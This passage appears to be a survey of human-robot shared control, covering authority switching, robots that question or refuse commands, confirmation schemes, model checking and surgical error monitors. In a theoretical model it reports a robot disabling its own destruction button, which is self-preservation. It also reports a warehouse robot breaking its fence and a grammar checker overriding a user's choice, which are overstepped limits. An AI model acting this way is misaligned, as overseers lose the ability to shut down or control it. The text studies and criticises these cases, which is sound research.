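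Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2, though only 19 people answered. A system that gave control to the most confident person would favour novices over people who performed better. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, and expertise had no significant effect on that preference.

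The study had only five experienced operators, so it can only suggest how experienced operators behave. Its robot also failed by getting stuck, which favors operators who wait before intervening. Near a ledge, where the robot could fall, the novices' habit of intervening early might be safer.

### Flip-Team and the likelihood of intervention

Flip-Team, the method in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, plans transfers of control using an "override propensity", p. This is the likelihood that the human takes over when doing so would help but the robot has not requested it. Flip-Team assigns a penalty h to a human takeover, for the effort and attention it requires, and a penalty a to a request by the robot.

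Suppose the robot is driving, and leaving it in control would cost D more than human control from now on. The expected extra costs are then:

- D if nobody acts
- h + (1 − p) × D if the robot relies on the human to step in
- h + a if both agree to a handover

With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and D = 0.6, doing nothing has a loss of 0.6 and an agreed handover has a loss of 0.5. Relying on the human has a loss of 0.48 if p is 0.7, which makes it the best choice, but 0.72 if p is 0.3, which makes it the worst. Relying on the human can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. If the estimated propensity p is lower, the paper suggests alerting the human or making it easier to take over.

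The test simulated both a human and a drone that had to descend to a set height. Flip-Team's total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant autonomy. A simple rule that called the human whenever the drone was too far from its target had the worst total cost, 55.3, because it did not account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human would not respond.

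Flip-Team models the probability p that the operator intervenes, but not whether the intervention is right. It treats the quality of human control as a fixed, known cost. Two operators who each step in 70% of the time have the same p, even if one is usually correct and the other keeps driving vehicles towards ledges. The method for estimating p from experience counts interventions regardless of their outcomes. Combining p with the decision quality in the model by Scerri and colleagues would fill this gap but would also bring back the problem of measuring that quality.

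### When each side rates the other as failing

An operator who misses the drop at the ledge will think the vehicle is stuck, while software that misclassifies a ramp as a drop will flag a safe command as dangerous. Either error also makes the other party look wrong, so their assessments of each other can't determine who should have control.

Systems differ in who decides when control changes hands. In Flip-Team, the human can take control from the robot, but the robot needs the human's consent to take control, even if the human has overlooked a hazard. Letting only the software switch control was the least tiring arrangement in Chiou and colleagues' simulation, but it leaves the operator no remedy when the software misjudges the goal. When both can switch, they may keep taking control from each other. Chiou and colleagues built in a pause of a couple of seconds after each switch, but it did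 not prevent this.

Past accuracy gives some guidance about which to follow when the operator and robot disagree. Suppose the operator is right 95% of the time and the robot 80%, their errors are independent, and, before either gave a verdict, going forward and stopping were equally likely to be right. The operator is right and the robot wrong in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. When they disagree, the operator is therefore right 83% of the time. If the operator's accuracy is 85%, this drops to 59%.

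Whether to follow the operator should depend on how bad each error would be, as well as on who is more reliable. Even an 83% chance that the operator is right may not justify going over a ledge. If a correct decision to go forward is worth +1, a wrong one −10 and staying put 0, going forward is worth 0.83 − 1.7, or about −0.9. The vehicle should stay where it is for the moment, although the operator is probably right. The operator would have to be right in about 91% of such disagreements to justify going forward.

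Users can settle some disputes in advance. The Electric Elves let them forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require Friday to ask in particular situations. For unforeseen disputes, Chiou and colleagues suggest negotiation. An operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the software could insist on taking it in an emergency. The software would also give its reasons for requesting control. A vehicle at a ledge can usually stand still during the negotiation, but an aircraft in a dive cannot stop, so its designers have to decide beforehand whose judgment prevails.

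## Questioning or refusing a command

A vehicle that can stop at a ledge has time to tell its operator about the drop and ask what to do. Some researchers propose designing robots around such exchanges, so that a robot may answer a command with a question, an objection or an alternative. An exchange can correct an operator's false belief, which a silent veto cannot do. It also lets the operator correct the robot when its sensors are wrong. But it takes time and attention, and the operator's answer may be as wrong as the original command.

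### Robots that ask for advice

*Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, describes an early system of this kind, called collaborative control. An operator drives a mobile robot from a handheld computer, and the robot can ask the operator for information while it works. In one test, the researchers put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The sonar detected an obstacle, and the robot stopped, sent the operator a camera image and asked whether it could drive through. The operator looked at the image and answered "yes", and the robot drove on.

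The robot decides which questions to ask based on the type of operator. Its software stores a profile of each type of user, with ratings for accuracy in answering questions and for expertise. A novice is rated 30 for both, a scientist 50 for accuracy and 100 for expertise, and an expert 100 for both. Each question has minimum ratings, which are higher when a wrong answer would be more dangerous.

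| Question from the robot | Accuracy needed | Expertise needed | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you come and help with my stalled motors? | 0 | 0 | Everyone |
| Is this a rock? | 0 | 50 | Scientist, expert |
| Can I drive through? | 50 | 50 | Scientist, expert |
| Shall I disable the collision safeguards? | 100 | 0 | Expert |

Fong and colleagues assumed these ratings in advance and kept them constant, so the robot could not learn that a particular novice answers well. The ratings also cannot be percentages of correct answers, because someone who got only 30% of yes-or-no questions right would do worse than a coin toss, and the robot could benefit from doing the opposite of what they advised.

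Fong and colleagues also accept that a robot may have to weigh an operator's answer rather than simply accept it. With measured figures for the operator's accuracy, the robot could do this by updating its own estimate. Suppose the vehicle's sensors indicate an 80% chance of a drop, and the operator says there is none. The chance of a drop falls to 31% if the operator is right 90% of the time, but only to 73% if the operator is right 60% of the time. In both cases the vehicle should stay where it is and look for more evidence. The robot must therefore be able to keep itself safe without the operator, which Fong and colleagues made a requirement of their design.

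Questions can also cause errors. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, watched eight people drive a robot around a cluttered laboratory. A light blinked when the robot had a question, and the driver had to stop driving to answer it. Some people put off answering while they were steering through tight spaces, and some never noticed the light. One man grew so tired of the questions that he ignored them until the robot refused to move. The robot also repeated a question because its battery voltage fluctuated around the level that triggered it, and another driver compared the messages to spam. When the robot asked for a new temperature limit, a third driver decided to "set it really high so I won't be bothered again".

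That driver gave a bad answer because of the question before it, so a robot that asks too often can make its operator less reliable. The study was small and deliberately collected impressions rather than measurements, and the researchers triggered some of the questions with false sensor data. It still revealed a problem with the robot's question about driving through something, which always came with a picture from the forward camera. One driver could not tell from the picture what the robot was asking about. At the ledge, a picture from a camera pointed too high would again leave out the drop, and the operator would repeat the mistake.

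### Conditions for accepting a command

Fong's robot asks about its surroundings. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built one that examines the command itself. They propose five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order to do X:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X?
3. Priority and timing: can it do X right now?
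4. Social role: does its relationship to this person oblige it to do X?
5. Permissibility: would doing X violate any norm?

A robot that refuses a command can explain why by naming the condition that failed. An operator who hears "I do not know how" can teach the robot, and one who hears "it is unsafe" can check the floor.

For the last two conditions, Briggs and Scheutz use a rule of inference:

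obliged(robot, X) and not permitted(robot, not X) ⇒ goal(robot, X)

The robot adopts X as a goal if it is obligated to do X and is not permitted to leave X undone. It is obligated to do what a supervisor wants, except for certain goals that only an administrator may set. It is permitted to leave X undone if X could harm anyone, including the robot itself.

In a demonstration of the rule, a Nao robot about 60 centimetres tall sat down and stood up on a table when a person told it to. When it was at the edge of the table, the person told it to walk forward, and it refused because there was "no support ahead". The person repeated the order, and the Nao objected that it was unsafe. The person said "I will catch you", and the Nao replied "Okay". When the person gave the order a third time, the Nao walked off the edge and the person caught it.

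The two refusals came from different parts of the software. At the first order, the robot had no record of the edge, so it accepted the goal and started the walking routine. That routine checked the sonar, found no surface, stopped, and recorded the reason. At the second order, that record was already in memory, so the rule about danger blocked the order before the routine could start.

The promise to catch the robot works through an exception in the rule about edges:

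no support ahead, and no known exception ⇒ moving forward may harm the robot

The promise "I will catch you" supplies the exception. The robot can then no longer infer that walking may harm it, so it is no longer permitted to refuse. It is still obligated to the supervisor, so it has to walk. The software never weighs the promise against the danger.

At the ledge, the same key press could come from an operator who hit the wrong key, one who had not seen the drop, or one who has a plan. An exchange like this could separate the three cases. When told about the drop, the first two operators will withdraw the command, while the third can explain that the vehicle will survive the fall. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* about a robot ordered off a cliff. They argue that an objection alerts the person if the order is a mistake,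 and a refusal still protects the robot's owner if the order is malicious. They add that saying "no" is also the usual first step in clearing up a misunderstanding between people.

A robot that refuses a command can still be useful. The benchmark *When Robots Say No* (2025) includes a robot that declines to lift an overloaded crate and offers to fetch a dolly instead.

Briggs and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that a robot can do harm merely by asking for clarification of an improper order, because the question can influence both the person who gave the order and anyone listening. A robot that is told to break a window and asks "which one?" implies that breaking windows is acceptable. Refusing the order avoids this problem. The evidence concerns improper orders more than dangerous slips.

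### When the assurance is false

The Nao falls if nobody catches it, and its software cannot check whether the person is close enough to catch it or intends to try. Briggs and Scheutz call the robot "credulous" in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Scientific American, 2017) and point out that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table. An honest person could cause the same fall by misjudging the distance. Likewise, an operator who has not seen the ledge may tell the vehicle in good faith that the floor continues.

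An assurance is therefore also input from a fallible person, and a robot could treat it as evidence. Suppose walking forward is worth 1 if the person catches the robot and −20 if it falls, while standing still is worth 0. Walking is then better only if the chance that the person will keep the promise is above 20/21, or about 95%. The 2015 rule doesn't take this probability into account. It lets the robot refuse because of any possible harm, however unlikely, and removes the objection completely once the robot accepts an assurance.

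The robot could look for outstretched hands before it steps off, or ask the operator to describe the drop. It could also accept assurances only from certain people. The fourth condition already gives some of this protection. In an example from Scientific American, a prankster tells a care robot to buy a pizza while the elderly woman in its care is asleep on a park bench. A robot that checks social roles would stay with her. But checking roles only establishes who may give orders, and an authorized supervisor can still be wrong about the floor.

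### Which refusals the operator may overrule

The person who promised to catch the Nao overruled its objection with three or four words. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a user should be able to do this depends on why the robot refused. They call a deliberate refusal "non-compliance" and hold that a robot must always justify it. The justification can be objective, such as an empty battery, normative, such as a law, or practical, such as another robot being due to do the job. They also set out which refusals a user may overrule. The examples in the last column apply their scheme to the ledge.

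| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? | Example at the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The battery is empty |
| Danger to the user | Yes | The operator is standing below |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No | A colleague is standing below |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | The fall may break the vehicle |
| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A regulation forbids the drop |
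| The task is inefficient | In an emergency | Another vehicle is already on its way down |

Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a medical robot that refuses a risky procedure the surgeon considers necessary. They think people should be able to overrule a refusal meant to protect them. Workers near an industrial robot, by contrast, cannot consent to a risk its operator takes on their behalf. To overrule a refusal, the user must show they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the objection is ethical or legal, they must also answer it in a dialogue.

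Suppose the operator is standing under the ledge and orders the vehicle to drive down. The vehicle warns of the danger and drives down if the operator accepts the risk. If a colleague is standing there instead, the vehicle stays where it is, whatever the operator replies.

Slavkovik and colleagues let users overrule refusals that protect only the user. Yet they hold that the owner of a robot guide dog should have no choice if the owner says "go" as a driver runs a red light, because obeying would cause serious harm. The difference is probably that the surgeon knows the risk, while the blind pedestrian does not know about the car. A designer would then also need to require that the user has understood the warning and had time to consider it, since pressing "confirm" by reflex does not amount to accepting the risk.

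The rule for bystanders can be too strict. Suppose the person below is trapped and running out of air, and the vehicle carries oxygen. The fall might injure them, but without the oxygen they will die. Under the scheme, an emergency can justify damaging the machine but not endangering other people. Slavkovik and colleagues base the prohibition on bystanders' inability to consent, but this bystander may be giving consent by shouting for the vehicle to come.

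Whether the user can overrule a refusal also depends on how the robot classifies its objection. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. They treat this as a moral objection, which the user may overrule after a dialogue, although the emails would harm people who have not consented. If the assistant classified the emails as a danger to others, its refusal would be final. Having the user accept liability may help compensate the victims, but it does not prevent the harm.

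Examining every command in this way would slow a robot down. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest three ways to decide which ones to examine. Designers can list suspect types of command in advance, or they can set triggers, such as a low battery or a record of accidents after human drivers take over at night. A robot could also examine a random sample of commands and learn which kinds tend to cause trouble. Random sampling would be a poor safeguard near a ledge, where a single unexamined command could send the robot over the edge.

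### Disobeying a command to serve a plan

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that a robot that only obeys cannot contribute what it knows. A good teammate sometimes sees what others miss, which is why a guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car is valuable. Mirsky distinguishes intelligent disobedience from rejecting single commands. For example, a guide robot may recognise that the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage. It should then propose another route at the turn instead of waiting until the crossing.

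To do this, the robot needs more than a check on the present command. Mirsky relies on a model with five steps, developed with Peter Stone, which would work as follows at the ledge:

1. Standing objectives: the vehicle must stay in working order and endanger nobody.
2. Immediate objective: the operator wants it to go forward.
3. Plan recognition: the operator is probably trying to reach someone on the floor below.
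4. Consistency check: the fall would disable the vehicle before it got there.
5. Mediation: the vehicle points out a ramp behind it, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the command.

Offering to use the ramp helps the operator more than just refusing. But the offer depends on the third step, inferring the operator's goal, and the robot can be highly confident in the wrong goal. If the operator wanted to inspect the ledge, the ramp doesn't help. Proposing the ramp is much safer than driving to it because the operator can decline.

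Mirsky describes disobedience at several levels of autonomy, and some of the examples are much easier to defend than others. A robot vacuum cleaner refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path, a surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding, and a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. The vacuum cleaner's owner can pick up the animal and restart the machine, but the warehouse robot breaks a limit that its designers set and that people outside the fence may be relying on. In another example, a grammar checker corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion, which overrides a decision the user has already made.

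Mirsky would begin with settings in which robot and operator fully share objectives, the robot has clear limits on what it may decide, and human designers keep ultimate control. Mirsky also warns that people might defeat a robot's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey. The Intelligent Disobedience Game, which Mirsky later developed with Hornig, formalises only the choice between obeying and blocking, so it leaves out the option of proposing a better plan.

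### What a question costs

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a program of the same name that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The program is designed for robots whose planning software is a language model. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then picks the response with the lowest expected cost of error.

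| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction must be either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected costs are then

- execute: 20(1 − p)
- ask: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p
- refuse: 4p

Executing has a lower expected loss than asking when 20 − 20p < 2 − p, that is, when p is above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when 4p < 2 − p, that is, when p is below 40%. Between these limits the robot should ask. At p = 90%, for example, the expected loss is 2 for executing, 1.1 for asking and 3.6 for refusing. If the loss from an unsafe action were 100 instead of 20, the robot would execute only above about 99% but would still refuse only below 40%, so it would ask more often without refusing more often.

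For an instruction that is either clear or ambiguous, refusing is never the best choice, and the robot executes above 83%.

Derner assigns a penalty of 2 to a question about an unsafe instruction because the person may insist and the robot may then comply. The question itself accounts for 1. The other 1 corresponds to a robot that executes 5% of the unsafe instructions a person confirms, with a penalty of 20 for each (0.05 × 20 = 1). Changing that percentage shows how a robot that complies more often should behave.

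| Unsafe instructions that get through after a question | Cost of asking about one | Execute if p is above | Refuse if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 95% | 25% |
| 5% | 2 | 95% | 40% |
| 20% | 5 | 94% | 63% |
| 50% | 11 | 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 21 | 83% | 83% |

In the last row, the robot should never ask, because it would do whatever the operator said anyway. The Nao comes close to this if it believes every promise. The top row fits an operator who always withdraws an unsafe command after hearing the reason, or a robot that never gives in. Questions are therefore most useful when the robot can tell a good answer from a bad one, or when the operator listens to its reasons.

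CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It then computes its probabilities from these answers with a statistical formula that Derner fitted to 432 household instructions. Derner tested the program without further adjustment on three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. The tests used other household instructions, instructions for an assembly robot and a delivery robot, and a set of smart-home instructions written by other researchers.

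| Average cost per instruction | Household | Assembly and delivery | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| The model chooses, knowing the costs | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The model chooses, without the costs | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| The model writes a plan with no safeguard | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

CATWAY incurred a significantly lower penalty than these three alternatives in all 18 household comparisons and in 19 of the 36 others, and never a significantly higher one. It also executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model, even after a scripted person replied that the robot should go ahead. The alternatives executed very few unsafe instructions too, so this result is a weak basis for ranking the methods. CATWAY was also more cautious with clear household instructions, executing 72% of them at once, compared with 92% when the model chose directly. Each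 CATWAY decision took eleven answers from the model instead of one.

The ten classifications were not enough on their own because the model usually gave the same answer all ten times, so they provided little information about how certain that answer was. In two of the six set-ups, a version that used only these votes never executed a clear instruction, because even a unanimous "clear" was not enough for it to act. With one model, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes on the assembly and delivery instructions were correct, but the program asked an unnecessary question each time. Adding the ratings solved this problem.

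Derner tested a program's decisions about written text, and no robot carried them out. The text described the scene and the safety rules, so the program never had to deal with a ledge that the sensors had missed. The operator's replies were also scripted, whereas real operators may answer only part of a question or, like some of Fong's drivers, may have stopped reading the questions.

### Confirmation as a response to expected errors

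A robot may question a command because a wrong one can do harm. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive another reason, using a robot that does not try to find out what its operator wants. The robot aims to increase people's power, measured by how well they can reach a wide range of possible goals. It must eventually obey, because an operator whose commands have no effect can reach very few goals. But if it obeys immediately, a mistaken command can lead to the wrong goal. The robot has a further reason to wait before an irreversible action, because the action ends the operator's power to choose.

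Heitzig and Potham work this out for an operator who wants either A or B and presses the wrong button with probability ε each time. The robot commits itself in advance to act only after k matching inputs in a row, meaning one order and k − 1 confirmations. If the inputs do not match, the operator starts again. Each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching the goal by γ, which is slightly below 1. The robot picks the k that maximises

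γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ]).

The top line is the discounted chance that all k inputs are right. The term in square brackets is the chance that the inputs do not match, in which case the operator tries again.

At γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives 0.891 for immediate obedience, 0.964 for one confirmation and 0.958 for two, so one confirmation is best. With one confirmation, the robot does the wrong thing only if the operator errs twice in the same round, which reduces wrong actions from 10% of cases to about 1.2%.

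| Error rate per input | Best number of confirmations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 49% | 0 |

The number falls again at the end because inputs from an operator who errs nearly half the time contain almost no information, and more confirmations mostly cause delay.

Like the noisily rational model, the calculation treats errors as independent, so repeated confirmation guards against slips but not against errors the operator makes because they haven't seen a ledge. Asking "have you seen the drop ahead?" instead of "are you sure?" lets the robot check for both.

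The same objective can lead a robot to refuse commands that its operator intends. In another of Heitzig and Potham's models, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. This conflicts with the view that a command to stop should be final. Heitzig and Potham derive these results from small theoretical models and leave experiments to later work.

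### Acting, asking or learning

Sometimes a command is sound but the robot cannot carry it out well. Asking what the operator wants does not help in this case, because the robot needs a demonstration. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that distinguishes this case from an ambiguous command.

The arm's control software proposes ten movements. A second program predicts what the cameras would show after each one, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. The model then estimates the probability that each result is what the user asked for, and adds the option "none of the above". The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.

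- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the user which they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct the movement, and it learns from the correction.

A user may ask for a block to go into the hole on the side of their "dominant hand". The robot does not know whether the user is left-handed, so it should consider both holes. Vision-language models tend to be overconfident and choose one. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list the possible intentions and their probabilities before it judges the movements.

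The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to control how often a list of options leaves out a right answer. The researchers collected 80 test cases with known answers. For each, they recorded the largest shortfall in the task, meaning how far the model's probability for a right answer fell below 1. To include a right answer in at least 85% of new cases, the robot keeps every option whose shortfall is no larger than the 69th smallest of the 80 (0.85 × 81 is 68.85, which rounds up to 69). The guarantee holds if new cases resemble the old ones and the descriptions of the predicted results are accurate.

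With ambiguous instructions, asking raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points over a version that did not calibrate the model's confidence. The robot also needed less physical help. When it put a cup in a bin, people spent 6% of the time correcting it, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in and 16% when the robot asked because its control programs disagreed. On the more precise task of inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single time step of help, however long the user took to answer, so the reduction in help may be smaller in practice.

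Unlike CATWAY, this method does not account for how serious an error would be. A 15% error rate may be acceptable when the mistake is a cup in the wrong bin, but not when a vehicle is at a ledge. Designers could demand 99% coverage, but that would require at least 99 cases. With only 80, the robot would have to keep every option on its list and ask about every command.

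## Checking a command by other means

When a robot asks its operator about a command, the same person may be wrong again. Engineers can also check a command, or a whole system, against other evidence, without estimating how competent the operator is. Some of these checks happen before anyone uses the robot, and others happen while it is moving.

### Proofs that allow for wrong steps

In model checking, engineers describe the machine, its surroundings and the operator as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and write down a safety requirement. An exhaustive search then either finds a sequence of steps that breaks the requirement or proves that the model contains none. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, contrast this with simulation, which tests only chosen scenarios. They add that safety analysis has traditionally treated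 the operator as a protection against hazards rather than a possible source of them.

To include the operator's errors, engineers need a list of them. Hollnagel's list, which Askarpour reproduces, has eight simple forms: repeating an action, reversing the order, leaving an action out, acting too early, acting too late, substituting one action for another, letting an unrelated action intrude, and inserting an action from elsewhere in the task. Bolton and colleagues classify errors by how they depart from the task plan. Askarpour and colleagues wrote the simple forms of error in temporal logic, combined them with a model of a robot and its workplace, and checked whether the combined model met a requirement for the worker's physical safety.

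Suppose the tracked vehicle can let itself down over a ledge on a cable. The procedure has five commands:

1. "Hook" fastens the cable to a pipe.
2. "Cable mode" switches off the automatic stop at drops.
3. "Lower" takes the vehicle over the edge and down to the floor below.
4. "Drive mode" switches the automatic stop back on.
5. "Unhook" releases the cable.

The requirement is that the vehicle never drives with the cable unhooked and the automatic stop off. If the operator gives all five commands in order, the requirement holds throughout. If the model lets the operator leave out one command, the search finds two hazards.

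| Command left out | What happens | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | The vehicle drives over the ledge without a cable | Broken |
| Cable mode | The automatic stop holds the vehicle at the edge | Holds |
| Lower | The vehicle stays on the upper floor | Holds |
| Drive mode | The vehicle lands safely, then drives on with nothing to stop it at the next drop | Broken |
| Unhook | The vehicle lands safely but stays tied to the pipe | Holds |

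The missing "Drive mode" is the harder hazard to foresee, because nothing goes wrong until the vehicle reaches another ledge. Engineers could fix both faults by adding a sensor that detects whether the cable is hooked and allowing cable mode only when it is. A new search would then find no dangerous omission, assuming the sensor works. To check what happens if the sensor fails, they would have to add sensor faults to the model.

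The search does not depend on the reason for an error. An operator who forgot the "Drive mode" command and one who thought the vehicle switched by itself both leave out the same command. Some models do represent the reason. Programmable User Models, which Askarpour also reviews, keep the machine's actual state separate from the user's idea of it, so they can show where a design makes its modes easy to confuse. However, they are large and take a lot of work to adapt to a new application.

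Model checking takes none of the operator's time, but the models grow quickly. If an operator may leave out any combination of five commands, there are 32 possible sequences, and with 20 commands more than a million. Askarpour notes that breaking a job into tasks does not always shrink the model, especially when several people take part, and that such models can rarely be reused for another job. Curzon and Blandford instead proved that designing a machine by certain rules makes certain user errors impossible. Askarpour objects that this ignores realistic cases in which people err anyway.

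Such a proof is conclusive only about the model, so a ledge missing from the model can still destroy the vehicle. Askarpour's review compares the methods by what they can represent, not by how many accidents they have prevented.

### Rehearsing a command

Engineers can also test individual commands before a robot carries them out. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so operators can't steer a rover there in real time. Rover teams write a sequence of commands, run it in a simulator and check the result before sending the commands.

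A rehearsal at the ledge would show the operator the vehicle falling, which would reveal an unseen drop as well as a wrong key press. This makes rehearsal one of the few checks that can make up for missing information, but only if the simulator's map includes the ledge. If the map comes from the same camera the operator is using, the rehearsal may show the vehicle rolling across solid floor.

Rehearsal suits robots that receive a few long commands. Watching a ten-second preview of each of 200 short movements would add 33 minutes to the operator's work.

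Surgical robots need a much faster version. The surgeon sits at a console, and the robot's arms copy the surgeon's hand movements inside the patient. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted attacks on teleoperated surgical robots*, developed a check for the RAVEN II, a research robot whose software sends the motors a new command every millisecond. They were concerned with attackers who alter commands, but the check examines a command's effect and not its origin, so it could also stop a jerk of the surgeon's hand. It works in four steps:

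1. The software feeds each motor command into a simplified model of the arm, which covers the three joints that do most to position the instrument.
2. The model calculates how the arm would move in the next millisecond. The calculation takes about a hundredth of a millisecond.
3. The software compares three results (motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed) with limits learned from 600 normal runs. It raises an alarm only if all three exceed their limits.
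4. After an alarm, the software can hold the arm in its last safe position or stop the robot.

The check was meant to prevent the instrument from jumping more than a millimetre within one or two milliseconds, a limit based on advice from surgeons. Its average accuracy was 90%. In 1,925 simulated runs with altered surgeon inputs, it caught 89.8% of the dangerous jumps, compared with 53.3% for the robot's existing safety checks. The check flags a jump one control cycle, or one millisecond, ahead, which gives software enough time to withhold the command but is far too short to warn a surgeon.

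False alarms are the main drawback. The check raised one in 12.4% of the harmless runs, compared with 7.7% for the existing checks. About a fifth of the test runs contained a dangerous jump, so roughly two alarms in three were correct. If only one run in 1,000 were dangerous, more than 99% of alarms would be false, and each false alarm might halt an operation. The check also relies on the readings the robot sends back. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) points out that methods of this kind cannot detect tampering with those readings.

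### Monitoring a surgeon's movements

Most surgical slips, such as needing several attempts to position a needle or letting an instrument drift out of view, do not involve a sudden jump. Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, built a monitor for such errors. One neural network uses the robot's movements to identify which step the surgeon is performing, such as pushing the needle through tissue. A second network, trained only on that step, then classifies the movement as normal or faulty.

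They tested the monitor on recordings of surgeons suturing on a practice model, in which 144 of 793 steps contained an error, and on a simulated task of moving a block, to which they had added faults. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors the monitor finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The maximum score is 1.

| | Suturing | Moving a block |
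|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Average delay after the error | 57 milliseconds | 1,693 milliseconds |
| Errors detected before they occurred | 44% | 28% |

The monitor therefore gives no lead time on average. A simpler version that did not identify the step first was less accurate on suturing, with an F1 score of 0.72, but its alarm came an average of 221 milliseconds before the error. Identifying the step improves accuracy but takes up the time in which someone could act on the alarm. The timing also varied greatly from case to case, so neither average is a good guide to how much warning the monitor would give of a particular error.

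Later detectors are more accurate. *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh, 2022) describes a network trained on pairs of movements to learn how faulty ones differ from normal ones. Its two best versions reached F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.95, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 for ordinary networks. However, about 42% of the steps in the data counted as faulty, which makes a high score easier to reach than in an operating theatre where errors are rare. The detector also has to know which step the surgeon is performing.

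It checks for steps that go wrong, but not for steps that a surgeon leaves out or performs in the wrong order. Model checking is better for finding those.

Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, combined motion data with video and written descriptions of the steps and their typical errors. Their detector is designed for live use. Two earlier video methods could not work during an operation because one needed the whole recording and the other used later images to judge earlier ones. The new detector improved F1 scores by up to 5% on practice models and up to 16.6% on recordings of real operations.

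All of these detectors measure how well the surgeon carries out a movement. A neat stitch in the wrong place would probably pass, because it looks like any other neat stitch.

### A second operator or an oracle

A colleague can judge the purpose of a command as well as its execution. Suppose an operator gives 1,000 commands, 60 of them wrong, and a colleague checks each one for five seconds and catches nine out of ten errors. The colleague would spend 83 minutes catching 54 errors, or about a minute and a half for each. This check is worthwhile for commands that could destroy a vehicle, but not for ordinary steering.

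The colleague also has to be able to see what the operator missed. In Austin, a second remote worker might have corrected the answer about the school bus if the first had clicked the wrong button. But if the picture was misleading, a second worker looking at it could have given the same wrong answer.

To save time, a robot could consult somebody only about selected decisions. Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, studied software that shares control with an operator whose way of deciding it cannot observe. The software may put questions to an oracle, which is their term for an outside source of advice, such as a human expert. They compared three rules for when to ask:

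- The entropy rule estimates how much an answer would reduce the software's uncertainty, and asks if the reduction is large enough.
- The utility rule asks unless the software gives its preferred action a probability above 95%.
- The learning rule uses trial and error to find out in which situations asking leads to success.

In a simulated lunar lander, the operator chose an engine and the software decided whether to supply it with fuel. The oracle always had access to the best action.

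| When the software asked | Questions in 200 steps | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 34% |
| Entropy rule | 18 | 27% |
| Utility rule | 20 | 24% |
| Learning rule | 190 | 29% |
| Always | 200 | 0% |

The software still failed about a quarter of the time under the selective rules, so the figures do not support Avraham and Mirsky's claim that these rules come very close to constant questioning. Asking at every step during training and never afterwards had a slightly lower failure rate (22%) than any of the three rules, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the methods. The failures had little effect on the lander's total score, which was 212 without an oracle and 213 with constant advice.

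Advice from a poorly informed oracle can be worse than no advice. In one artificial task, the software and its partner had to accept one failure in order to succeed afterwards. The software failed 49% of the time without advice, 1% with constant advice from an oracle that understood the whole task, and 99% with constant advice from an oracle that knew only the partner's side. The last rate was so high because that oracle always recommended what looked best at the moment. An adviser who has the building's floor plan but has not seen the damage could mislead the vehicle at the ledge in the same way.

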